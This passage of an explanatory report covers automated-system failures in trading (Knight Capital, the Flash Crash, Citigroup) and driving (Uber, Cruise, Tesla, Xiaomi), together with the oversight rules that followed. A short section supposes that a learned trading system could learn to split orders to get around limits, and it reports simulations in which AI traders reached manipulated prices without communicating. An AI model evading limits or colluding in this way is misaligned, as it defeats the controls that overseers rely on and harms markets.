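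The high-risk duties are not binding yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, stand-alone systems in the listed fields must comply from 2 December 2027, and AI built into products that already fall under EU safety legislation must comply from 2 August 2028. An agent that only buys timber belongs to neither group, so even after those dates the furniture maker would have to set its own limits.

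## What trading failures show

Financial markets offer the best-documented failures of fast automated systems, because exchanges time-stamp orders to the millisecond and regulators publish detailed findings when they fine a firm. The programs behind the major failures of 2010, 2012 and 2022 were handwritten code that an engineer could read, so these cases show how much can go wrong through speed alone, even when the code is not opaque.

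### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost more than $460 million because a technician had failed to update one server. These details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order settling the US Securities and Exchange Commission's case against the firm.

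The faulty program was a router that split each customer's order, known as a parent order, into smaller child orders and sent them to exchanges. The router still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had relied on a counter to stop sending child orders once the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. From then on, if anyone switched Power Peg on, it would keep sending child orders after the parent order was complete.

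In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a new programme for small investors' orders at the New York Stock Exchange. Its programmers wrote new code to replace Power Peg, but reused the flag (a yes-or-no marker on an order) that had once activated the old code. From 27 July, Knight installed the new code in stages on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed the eighth. Nobody noticed, because Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check. As a result, the flag started the new code on seven servers but still started Power Peg on the eighth.

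At 8:01 on the morning of 1 August, an internal system at Knight began emailing a group of staff about an error, "Power Peg disabled". It had sent 97 of these messages by the time the market opened at 9:30. They were the first usable sign of trouble that day, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After the market opened, the eighth server processed 212 customer orders. Power Peg sent millions of child orders, which led to about 4 million trades, or nearly 19,000 for each customer order. Another part of Knight's system registered that the customers' orders were complete, but it did not pass this information to the router.

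After 45 minutes, Knight held $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies. It had also sold short $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others, which means that it had sold shares it did not own and now had to obtain them. Its gross position, the sum of the two, was $6.65 billion. On average, it grew by

$6.65 billion ÷ 2,700 seconds ≈ $2.5 million per second

Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions collected, but the limit did not block orders. If it had, it would have stopped the router within about one second, assuming the position grew at its average rate. At that rate, the position grew by nearly $7 million in the 2.7 seconds that an average driver needs to take over an automated car. Staff therefore had almost no time to fix the fault once the market opened, though they had an hour and a half before that.

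Senior staff saw the position growing at the open. The program they used to monitor it relied entirely on people watching, with no automatic alerts. It also did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account collected positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly trace a position to its source. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, and its engineers looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Those servers still contained Power Peg, so they began making the same error as the eighth.

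The engineers reasonably but wrongly suspected the newest code. They had access to every line of the program and still could not diagnose the problem in time, but they would not have needed a diagnosis to disconnect the router.

The SEC had adopted a rule against such failures in 2010. Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, requires brokers to have controls that block duplicate orders, orders with an erroneous price or size, and orders that would take a customer or the firm over a preset credit or capital threshold. The broker must review these controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify them every year. Knight checked orders entering its router but had no adequate check on those leaving it. Comparing the two would have exposed the error, since far more orders were leaving than entering.

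In its own reviews, Knight had listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but had not considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The firm had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its desks mistakenly traded on leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. It responded by fixing only that problem.

Knight agreed to pay $12 million, without admitting or denying the findings, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. The reconstruction took more than a year but was unusually complete. The SEC traced the loss from the flag and the missed server back to a code change seven years earlier. It could do so because the program consisted of readable instructions and belonged to a single company.

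### The Flash Crash and the dispute over its cause

The crash of 6 May 2010 involved trading programs from many companies at once. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes and regained almost all of them in the next fifteen. No economic news explained the fall. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) reports that shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from $39.98 to one cent and returned to $39.51, all within four minutes.

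Staff at the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, blamed a large sale in an already nervous market. A fund manager, later identified as Waddell & Reed, wanted to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, futures whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, it used an algorithm that sold at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

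This rule is easy to understand, but its effect depends on what other traders do. If traders exchange 100,000 contracts in one minute, the algorithm sells 9,000 in the next, and if they exchange 200,000, it sells 18,000. This makes sense when high volume means many buyers. But in a panic, traders may pass the same contracts back and forth. Volume then rises even though few people want to keep what they buy, and the algorithm sells faster into a falling market.

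FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the fund manager sold about 35,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at CME, the Chicago exchange where the E-mini trades, paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, buyers returned and the price began to recover. The fund manager's algorithm kept selling until 2:51, so the exchange interrupted the fall without stopping the program that had apparently set it off. The pause applied only to the futures, and more than three minutes after it, Accenture's shares fell to one cent.

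Regulators took nearly five months to establish what had happened in a crash that lasted minutes. According to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, they released preliminary findings on 18 May and their main report on 30 September. Euromoney's *FX comment* (2010) reports that for the preliminary findings alone, the SEC analysed trades in more than 19 billion shares, as well as the best prices on offer at each exchange for over 7,800 securities in every millisecond of the day.

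In 2015 the US authorities accused Navinder Sarao, a futures trader in London, of spoofing, and alleged that this had also contributed to the crash. Spoofing means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them, to mislead other traders about supply or demand. Aldrich and colleagues tested the claim using completed trades and the order book, which lists orders waiting for a match. They found that sell orders had piled up in the hour before the crash, in a pattern consistent with spoofing, but at prices far from the current price. On the days they examined, orders that far away had little or no effect on later prices.

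They concluded that Sarao probably had not caused the crash and could not have foreseen it, and that the regulators' original explanation fitted the data. Sarao pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing in November 2016, but neither offence requires proof that the orders caused a crash.

Aldrich and colleagues are cautious about their conclusion because nobody can rerun that afternoon's market and researchers do not have the algorithms that were trading in it. The data could not rule out that some of those algorithms withdrew in response to Sarao's distant orders.

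Even the effect of the five-second pause is uncertain. As prices fell, reports of trades in a large index fund arrived later and later. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the reports began to be marked as late, and the recovery started immediately afterwards. Traders may have returned because of the pause, because they could again tell which prices were current, or both.

Each owner could read their own program, but nobody could read all the programs, and the crash arose from how they interacted. This made the market as a whole opaque to investigators.

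### Citigroup and the Nordic crash of 2022

On the morning of 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, share prices in several European countries dropped for a few minutes. The fall, often called the Nordic flash crash, coincided with a mistaken sale by Citigroup's London firm. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) fined the firm in a *Final Notice* (2024) that sets out the events almost minute by minute.

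A trader wanted to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million, but typed 58 million into the units field instead of the value field. One unit was worth more than $7,600, so the basket came to $444 billion. The trader then checked a field that normally shows the basket's value. Because the price data were missing, the software used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected for a sale.

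At 8:56 a window opened with 711 warnings. Only the first 18 were visible, and reading the rest would have meant scrolling through nearly 40 more screens. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the Bank of England's supervisory arm, 65 of the warnings came from hard limits and the rest from soft limits. The trader clicked "Override soft warnings" without reading them all. One soft limit applied to baskets of more than $100 million, but its warning did not state the total because market data was missing. A final window did show about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

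| What happened to the basket | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader entered it | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard limits blocked part of it | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trader released the rest | 291 | $196 billion |
| The trading system rejected some orders | 7 | $7 billion |
| Automatic checks suspended others during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
| No check stopped the remainder | 42 | $24.6 billion |
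| Citigroup sold shares before the trader cancelled | Parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

The hard limits stopped more than half of the basket by value, whatever the trader believed. The soft limits stopped none of it.

The trading algorithm also limited the damage because it was supposed to spread the sale over the rest of the day, which gave people minutes instead of seconds to react. At 9:07, about ten minutes after the first orders went out, the trader looked at a screen showing the desk's risk and saw a rapidly growing short position of $800 million instead of the expected holding of about $1.1 billion. The trader found the error and, after several attempts, cancelled the order at 9:10:30, having taken about a third as long to deal with the problem as to notice it.

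By then Citigroup had sold an average of about $1.7 million of shares a second. It lost $48 million. Within five minutes of the first sales, a broad index of European shares had fallen to just over 4% below its previous close. The FCA writes that the fall coincided with the sale, but does not say that the sale caused it.

The firm also employed people to watch for such errors. The team that monitored the firm's own trades had nobody available because of planned leave, and the desk covering for it did not escalate 284 alerts about unusually large orders. The desk's staff were calling other desks and checking the news to find out why the market was falling. A second team used software that filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. This team emailed the covering desk at 9:31, twenty minutes after the trader had cancelled the sale, and received no reply.

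A hard limit on the value of the whole basket would have prevented the incident. Citigroup had introduced one at its New York desk in 2013, set at $4 billion by the time of the crash, but not in London. Another safeguard suspended trading in a share if its price moved too far. Staff had raised the threshold from 5% to 15% when the pandemic unsettled markets in March 2020, and nobody reviewed it until after the crash.

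The Prudential Regulation Authority also criticised Citigroup for testing its systems one by one without following an order through all of them. The regulator had repeatedly raised concerns about the firm's trading controls since 2018. The two authorities fined the firm a total of £61.6 million, according to the Bank of England.

### What European rules require

The crash prompted the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) and national regulators to examine how firms check their orders. They found that most firms had such checks, but the checks varied widely and were not always robust. In February 2026, ESMA published further guidance, the *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*. The non-binding briefing explains what supervisors expect under RTS 6, the EU's binding technical standard for algorithmic trading.

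RTS 6 requires firms to have "kill functionality", the ability to cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders immediately. This prevents further trades but does not reverse completed ones, so Knight would still have held whatever it had already bought. The trader in charge and an independent risk function must also both monitor the firm's algorithms in real time, and ESMA does not accept the head of the trading desk as independent.

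Hard limits, which the briefing calls hard blocks, are compulsory. They restrict an order's price, value and volume, the number of messages a firm sends, and the number of times an algorithm can repeat a strategy automatically. Traders must not be able to override them, even with a colleague's consent, or get around them by splitting a blocked order into smaller ones. Changing a limit requires a review involving the risk and compliance departments.

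Soft blocks are strongly recommended but optional. ESMA advises firms to make traders do something deliberate before overriding one, such as re-entering the order's details, and to alert monitoring staff when several go off. In the Citigroup case, a single click dismissed more than 600 warnings.

The briefing also covers the fault that ruined Knight. Suppose a customer wants 1,000 shares and the router splits this parent order into ten child orders of 100. A limit of 1,000 shares per order does not stop a malfunctioning router from sending thousands of extra child orders, because each one is within the limit. ESMA therefore expects firms to limit both the parent order and each child order, and to check that the running total of child orders does not exceed the parent order.

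For AI, ESMA relies partly on an existing rule that compliance staff must have at least a general understanding of the firm's algorithms. It concludes that the algorithms should be explainable and that firms must be able to explain how AI affects their decisions. A firm that buys an algorithm from another company keeps this responsibility and must be able to suspend the algorithm without the supplier's consent.

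It is good practice to consider new tests after retraining a machine-learning component, and ESMA warns that many small adjustments may add up to a major, untested change. The EU's AI Act does not currently treat AI trading as high-risk, so the human oversight duties in Article 14 do not apply.

The duty to explain is the hardest of these to apply to a learned system. A general understanding might mean knowing what data a neural network receives, what its developers trained it to do and how it performed in tests. A compliance officer could know all this and still be unable to explain why the network sold a particular share at 9:04.

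### The Consolidated Audit Trail

Regulators need to know what an algorithm sent to the market before they can ask why it sold. American investigators used to assemble this information from separate exchange records, requests to brokers and other databases. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) calls the process cumbersome and prone to error. Two records might have no common field that investigators could use to match them.

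In 2012 the SEC ordered the exchanges and FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, to plan a single system for tracking orders. The resulting Consolidated Audit Trail has been fully in operation since July 2024. It records where each order for shares or listed options in the US markets originated, how it was routed between firms and exchanges, whether it was changed or cancelled, and any trades that resulted. Each firm gives the order an identifier, and the system links these identifiers in a "daisy chain" so that investigators can follow the order from start to finish.

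Records of cancelled orders are essential for detecting spoofing, since spoofers hope their orders will never become trades. An older system, the electronic blue sheets, contains only completed trades.

The trail has been much more expensive than the SEC expected. In 2016 the SEC estimated annual costs of about $55.8 million, but the initial budget for 2025 exceeded $248 million. One reason is that the system took in 154 trillion events in 2024, while the original plan anticipated about 14.6 trillion records a year. The exchanges and FINRA have since reduced the budget to about $156 million for 2026, or roughly one dollar per million events at the 2024 volume.

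Regulators have also removed personal information from the trail. In 2020 the SEC let the trail's operators stop collecting social security numbers, dates of birth and account numbers. In February 2025 it extended this to the names, addresses and years of birth of people in the US. In January 2026 it made these changes permanent and allowed the operators to delete such details from existing records. Investigators can still follow one customer's trading across several brokers with a coded identifier, but they have to ask a broker who the customer is.

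The trail's future is uncertain. A federal appeals court overturned an order on its funding in 2025, opponents brought a new challenge in March 2026, and another lawsuit disputes the SEC's authority to require the system. The SEC has begun reviewing the trail's purpose, design, cost and security. The privacy objections are serious, because a database of everyone's trades is an attractive target for hackers and a powerful tool for surveillance. But investigators lose time when they have to combine separate sources, as they did during their five months of work on the Flash Crash.

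Even a complete audit trail covers only what passes between firms and the market. It would have shown Knight's millions of child orders and Citigroup's sales, but not the server Knight failed to update or the 711 warnings at Citigroup. Investigators would still have needed each firm's internal records to find the cause.

### What carries over to learned systems

Like the cap on timber orders, the controls that Knight and Citigroup's London desk lacked would work just as well on a neural network. Between them, the two firms had no account limit that blocked orders, no cumulative check on child orders, no hard limit on the whole basket and no procedure for disconnecting a faulty system before anyone had diagnosed it.

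ESMA describes firms that already use neural networks or generative AI to produce trading signals, which conventional algorithms then turn into orders, often without human involvement. The firm may be unable to explain a signal, but it can still check each resulting order against a readable hard limit before it reaches the market.

Diagnosing a failure is harder with a learned system. The SEC could identify Knight's missing code and misplaced counter, and say that a test in 2005 could have revealed the fault. A learned system may contain no faulty line of code. It is also harder to repair. Knight could have deleted Power Peg, but a firm that retrains a neural network to remove one behaviour may change others.

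Readable code also helps establish responsibility, since a programmer can explain what each rule was for. In *Quoine v B2C2*, a dispute over cryptocurrency trades, Singapore's courts looked at what the programmer knew and intended. When training produced the rule, there may be no programmer who intended it.

Learned systems may also get around limits in ways that conventional programs do not. A human trader might evade a limit by splitting a blocked order. Power Peg could not have done this because nobody had programmed it to. A learning system rewarded for completing sales might learn to split orders because smaller ones go through, without understanding that it was evading a rule. Cumulative limits are therefore more important for learned systems.

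Other harms could arise even when every order stays within the limits. According to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese article on AI in finance, researchers at the Wharton School simulated AI programs trading with one another. The programs could arrive at manipulated prices without communicating, by repeatedly responding to each other's trades. A limit on order size would not detect this, so somebody would have to look for the pattern across firms, which is one argument for keeping a consolidated audit trail.

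### Proposals to halt a whole market

Few firms let AI agents trade by themselves. In a Bank of England and FCA survey reported by 凤凰网, 80% of responding financial firms used AI agents, but only 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy and fewer than 10% expected agents to execute trades within the next year. The firms described their own practices, and only about 100 completed the whole survey. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not allow AI to decide on trades by itself. Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, similarly said in the speech *Agents of change* that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research.

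Breeden warned that this could change quickly. If agents at many firms respond to events in the same way, they could all sell at once and deepen a market fall. Requiring a person to approve every action is probably unrealistic, so Breeden suggested exploring guardrails similar to circuit breakers or kill switches. These would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. The Bank is working with Germany's central bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements on simulations to find out which features of agents lead to herding.

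The idea has gained support within the Bank. In September, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* (Popowicz, 2026) reported that the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, wanted such a switch. In November, Jonathan Hall, a member of its Financial Policy Committee, warned that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers, according to *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026). The committee examined the same risk in its assessment that month (*Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, Business Quarter, 2026). Members of Parliament had earlier accused the Bank of taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI. *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (Reuters, 2026) describes a letter in which the Bank rejected that charge.

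The nearest precedent for a market-wide halt is the five-second trading pause during the Flash Crash. The pause was automatic and applied to algorithms and people alike, so nobody had to diagnose the problem or tell them apart first. But it covered only one contract on one exchange, and shares elsewhere continued to collapse. A halt for AI agents alone would require identifying their orders, including those that a conventional algorithm sends on an AI system's signal. A halt for everyone avoids that problem, but it prevents investors from selling when they need to for unrelated reasons and leaves firms with half-completed trades.

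Suppliers of AI systems could also become able to stop trading. In the British survey, outside companies provided 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important, and three suppliers accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported. Only 24% of firms said they understood these outside systems in depth. If many trading agents came to depend on one supplier, that supplier might be able to halt them all within seconds, but a faulty software update could do the same by accident.

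## What automated-driving crashes show

Trading can pause for five seconds without hurting anyone, but a car at speed needs time and distance to stop. Automated cars also differ from the programs behind the trading failures, which an engineer could read, because they rely on learned components, such as software that classifies a shape ahead as a pedestrian or a parked van. After a crash, investigators therefore want to know whether a person could have stopped the car and how much the recorded data can establish about a system that nobody can fully read.

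The driver's role depends on the system. At level 2, a form of driver assistance, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road throughout. At level 3, the driver may look away but must take over on request. At level 4, the system needs no driver, at least on certain roads and in certain conditions.

### Tempe, March 2018

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its automated driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was at the wheel, employed by Uber to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents without assigning legal fault.

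The car had radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Uber gave the investigators its data for the whole trip and a playback of the final seconds, from which they compiled a timeline:

| Seconds before impact | System's label for Herzberg | Prediction and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | First detection, by radar; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
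| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; system plans to steer round |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; system suppresses braking for one second |
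| 0.2 | Bicycle | Alert sounds; system plans to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | | Vasquez turns the wheel |

The system detected Herzberg early but did not predict that she would cross in front of the car. Each time her label changed, the software treated her as a new object and did not use her earlier positions, which would have shown her moving across the road. It predicted that anything labelled "other" would stay where it was and that a vehicle or bicycle would travel along its lane. It could predict that someone would cross away from a crosswalk only if it consistently labelled them as a pedestrian, and it never gave Herzberg that label.

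Uber had built in the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. The delay applied when avoiding a collision would require braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or a very abrupt change in braking. During that second, the system could check the hazard and look for another path, or the operator could take over, but the system did not alert the operator that the delay had begun. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow the car gradually.

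This rule ignored the benefit of a slower impact. Braking at 7 metres per second squared from the moment the system recognised the emergency would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph (63 km/h) to about 18 mph, if the brakes had reached full force at once. Uber's limit on abrupt braking would have reduced that benefit considerably.

The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which Uber's system switched off because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritise one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's path. The car's emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, drove a real car at a dummy with a bicycle, and the car either avoided it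 or slowed significantly.

Vasquez had an unobstructed view of Herzberg for the full 5.6 seconds, but the car was leaving a bend at first, and drivers in a bend tend to look along their own lane. The car reached the straight 3.9 seconds before impact, 243 feet (74 metres) away. The NTSB calculates that full braking within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped the car in time, and concludes that an attentive operator had two to four seconds to respond.

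The 1.9 seconds is a low estimate of the time available to react, because it appears to come from subtracting the braking time from the time to impact, and a braking car takes longer to cover the same distance than one at constant speed. Full braking from that speed takes about 73 feet, which leaves 170 feet, or 2.6 seconds, to react. An operator who took the average 2.7 seconds to take over would therefore have hit Herzberg at about 14 mph, or missed her if she had moved clear by then.

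Video from a camera facing Vasquez showed that, for 34% of the time the car was moving, she was looking at the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. She looked there 23 times in the three minutes before the crash, and looked up about a second before impact. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, which displayed the route and let operators flag unusual events, but its log contained no interaction at that time. Records from a streaming service showed that her account had been playing a television programme throughout the trip.

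The video showed where Vasquez looked but not what was on the phone's screen, because the phone was out of the camera's view. According to Fox News' *Uber driver behind the wheel in fatal self-driving vehicle crash pleads guilty*, her lawyers said she was reading Uber's staff messaging app while the programme played on another phone on the passenger seat.

The forward-facing video was also misleading, because the camera handled the darkness badly and showed Herzberg only about two seconds before impact. Police repeated the approach at night with an officer standing in for Herzberg, and the officer driving could see the stand-in from 637 feet away.

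The investigators could explain how the system handled each label, because people had written those rules. They could not explain as precisely why it labelled Herzberg, a woman with a bicycle, as a vehicle, because developers usually train the part of a driving system that labels objects on examples. Uber later simulated the crash with its September 2018 software, which labelled Herzberg correctly at about 88 metres and braked in time. The simulation is evidence that the later version handled this scene better, but it does not show why the earlier version mislabelled her.

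### Who took the blame

In March 2019 a county attorney wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber and advised the police to look further into Vasquez's conduct, according to Fortune (2019). *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* reports that prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). There was no trial, so no jury weighed her conduct against Uber's. Uber had settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash.

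This outcome seems to fit a pattern that Elish (2019) describes in *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a "moral crumple zone", the person nearest to an automated system takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the reputation of the technology and the companies behind it. Elish develops the idea from the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the loss of Air France Flight 447, and discusses the Tempe crash using early findings.

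Much of the full investigation supports the argument. Uber removed the second employee from its test cars about five months before the crash. It switched off the Volvo's emergency braking, programmed its own system to delay braking, and relied on one person to intervene. It also knew that operators became distracted, having caught 18 of them breaking its phone policy in the previous eleven months. Yet supervisors rarely checked the videos, and investigators found no sign that anyone had checked Vasquez's. The NTSB lists Uber's weak risk assessment and supervision among the contributing causes, along with Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs.

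But Elish's definition requires that the operator had limited control, and Vasquez had a working brake, a clear view and a few seconds. The NTSB names her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* asks whether it is reasonable to expect anyone to respond instantly when an automated car endangers others. Vasquez would not have needed to respond instantly if she had been watching the road. Still, her inattention was a predictable result of the job Uber had designed, because people are poor at monitoring a system that rarely fails.

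Tempe therefore fits the pattern only partly. Vasquez was partly at fault, but she alone was prosecuted for a crash that her employer had made more likely. Elish says that the argument concerns how the public assigns blame, not legal liability, and that some failures do not follow the pattern. After the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the blame fell on the manufacturer's software, partly because months of inquiry had taken place before the accidents became widely known.

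### San Francisco, October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a Nissan driven by a human hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her in front of a driverless robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked, ran over her and stopped. It then moved off with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres).

Cruise commissioned the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that the system misclassified the frontal impact as a side collision. It was supposed to pull over after a side collision, so it drove towards the kerb at up to 7.7 mph. It also did not detect that it was already in the kerb lane. According to Electrek (2024), one of the car's cameras had the woman's feet and lower legs in view from the impact until the final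 stop, and the software briefly detected them but never classified or tracked them.

Staying put would have been much safer here, although pulling over is often a sensible fallback. According to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency that regulates vehicle safety, Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles and told the agency that the updated software would have kept the car stationary.

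Staff in a remote assistance centre could see some of the crash but had almost no time to intervene. A car covers 20 feet in less than two seconds at a steady 7.7 mph, or in perhaps twice that time if it starts from rest. Fortune (2024) reports that the company's later inquiry could not establish exactly what these staff saw. According to notes from an internal interview, one operator saw the car "already pulling over to the side". Neither that operator nor a colleague who also watched the crash gave the outside investigators an interview.

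The car's own record was much better than the company's first account. According to an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, published by Cruise (2024), the company had a 14-second video within minutes of the crash, but it ended before the car moved off again. A full 45-second video from nine cameras was ready at 2:14 a.m., but the system notified nobody until 6:28 a.m., after it had processed the rest of the car's data. Meanwhile, an engineer worked out from remote assistance data that the car had dragged the woman, and told colleagues at 3:45 a.m.

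More than 100 employees had received this information before the company met regulators that day. Senior staff were focused on correcting news stories that blamed Cruise's car for the original collision. In the meetings they played or tried to play the full video and let it "speak for itself", without mentioning the dragging. In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly and in full. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permit on 24 October.

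The legal penalties concerned the written reports. A federal order required these reports to describe events before, during and after a crash. According to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, Cruise gave the agency the full video on 3 October but left the dragging out of the reports it filed that day and on 11 October. It first described the dragging in a report on 3 November. In September 2024 it agreed to pay a civil penalty of $1.5 million and to report regularly on its software, operations and safety measures.

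Cruise also agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, the U.S. Attorney's Office announced in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Prosecutors can revive the charge if the company breaks the agreement. The consequences inside the company were larger. The chief executive resigned, and Cruise dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its employees, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

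The sources differ on whether Cruise intended to mislead. Quinn Emanuel, a firm that Cruise and General Motors had hired, blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude, but found that the evidence did not establish intent. The firm interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors but no regulators. In the later criminal settlement, Cruise accepted responsibility for a charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation.

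Investigators could reconstruct the car's movements more exactly than the meetings about them, and they could not establish some facts about Cruise's conduct. Forensic examiners could not determine which video the Department of Motor Vehicles had seen, and Cruise's incident database listed who had opened it but not whether they had looked at the photographs of the scene.

### Benavides v. Tesla

Regulators can demand data, and Uber supplied it voluntarily in the Tempe investigation, but injured people often depend on the manufacturer for it. They also cannot simply rely on an NTSB accident report, because US law bars courts from admitting any part of one in a civil suit for damages.

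On 25 April 2019 George McGee drove a Tesla Model S through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 mph while bending down to look for a dropped phone. Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, was steering. The car hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo. McGee could have stopped the car by looking up and braking in time. McGee also had a foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's speed control. Tesla emphasised this in its defence.

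The dispute over the data took years. The Washington Post reported in August 2025 that Tesla had said it could not find the key recording. The car had assembled a "collision snapshot" of video and other data, sent it to Tesla's servers within minutes and then deleted its own copy. An independent hacker working for the plaintiffs found traces of the transfer in data from the car's computer. Tesla then located the file and denied deliberately hiding it. The plaintiffs used the recovered data to argue that Autopilot had detected obstacles ahead but not warned McGee.

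In August 2025 a Miami jury found Tesla 33% responsible. It awarded Angulo $23.1 million and the estate of Benavides $19.5 million, and added punitive damages of $200 million. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, finding that the trial evidence "more than supported" it. Unlike the criminal case in Tempe, this one divided responsibility between the driver, who bore most of it, and the company.

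Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama, and U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the case as pending. On 9 July, Washington Legal Foundation (2026) filed a brief supporting Tesla, and the Chamber joined a coalition brief objecting that the verdict would require carmakers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. The attorneys general of the three states want the court to reverse the verdict or, failing that, to limit punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Tesla owes $42.6 million in compensation, so that limit would reduce the punitive award to about $128 million.

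### The Xiaomi crash and the ten-second rule

On 29 March 2025 a Xiaomi SU7, an electric car, crashed on an expressway in the Chinese province of Anhui, killing three university students. Roadworks had closed part of the road and diverted traffic to the other carriageway. The driver was using Xiaomi's driver-assistance system. Three days later the company published a log:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
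| 22:27:17 | Driver switches the system on at 116 km/h |
| 22:36:48 | System warns the driver to hold the wheel |
| 22:44:24 | System warns of an obstacle and starts to slow |
| 22:44:25 | Driver takes over, steers left and presses the brake pedal 31% of the way |
| 22:44:26 | Driver presses the pedal 38% of the way |
| 22:44:26 to 22:44:28 | Car hits a concrete barrier; last confirmed speed about 97 km/h |

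The warning came two to four seconds before impact, and the driver took over about one second later. This was much faster than the average in takeover studies, but it made little difference. Even if the driver had braked firmly at once, at 7 metres per second squared, the car would have needed 4.6 seconds and 74 metres to stop from 116 km/h. To avoid the barrier, the driver would have had to notice the roadworks before the system detected them, and the law requires drivers using driver assistance to pay that much attention.

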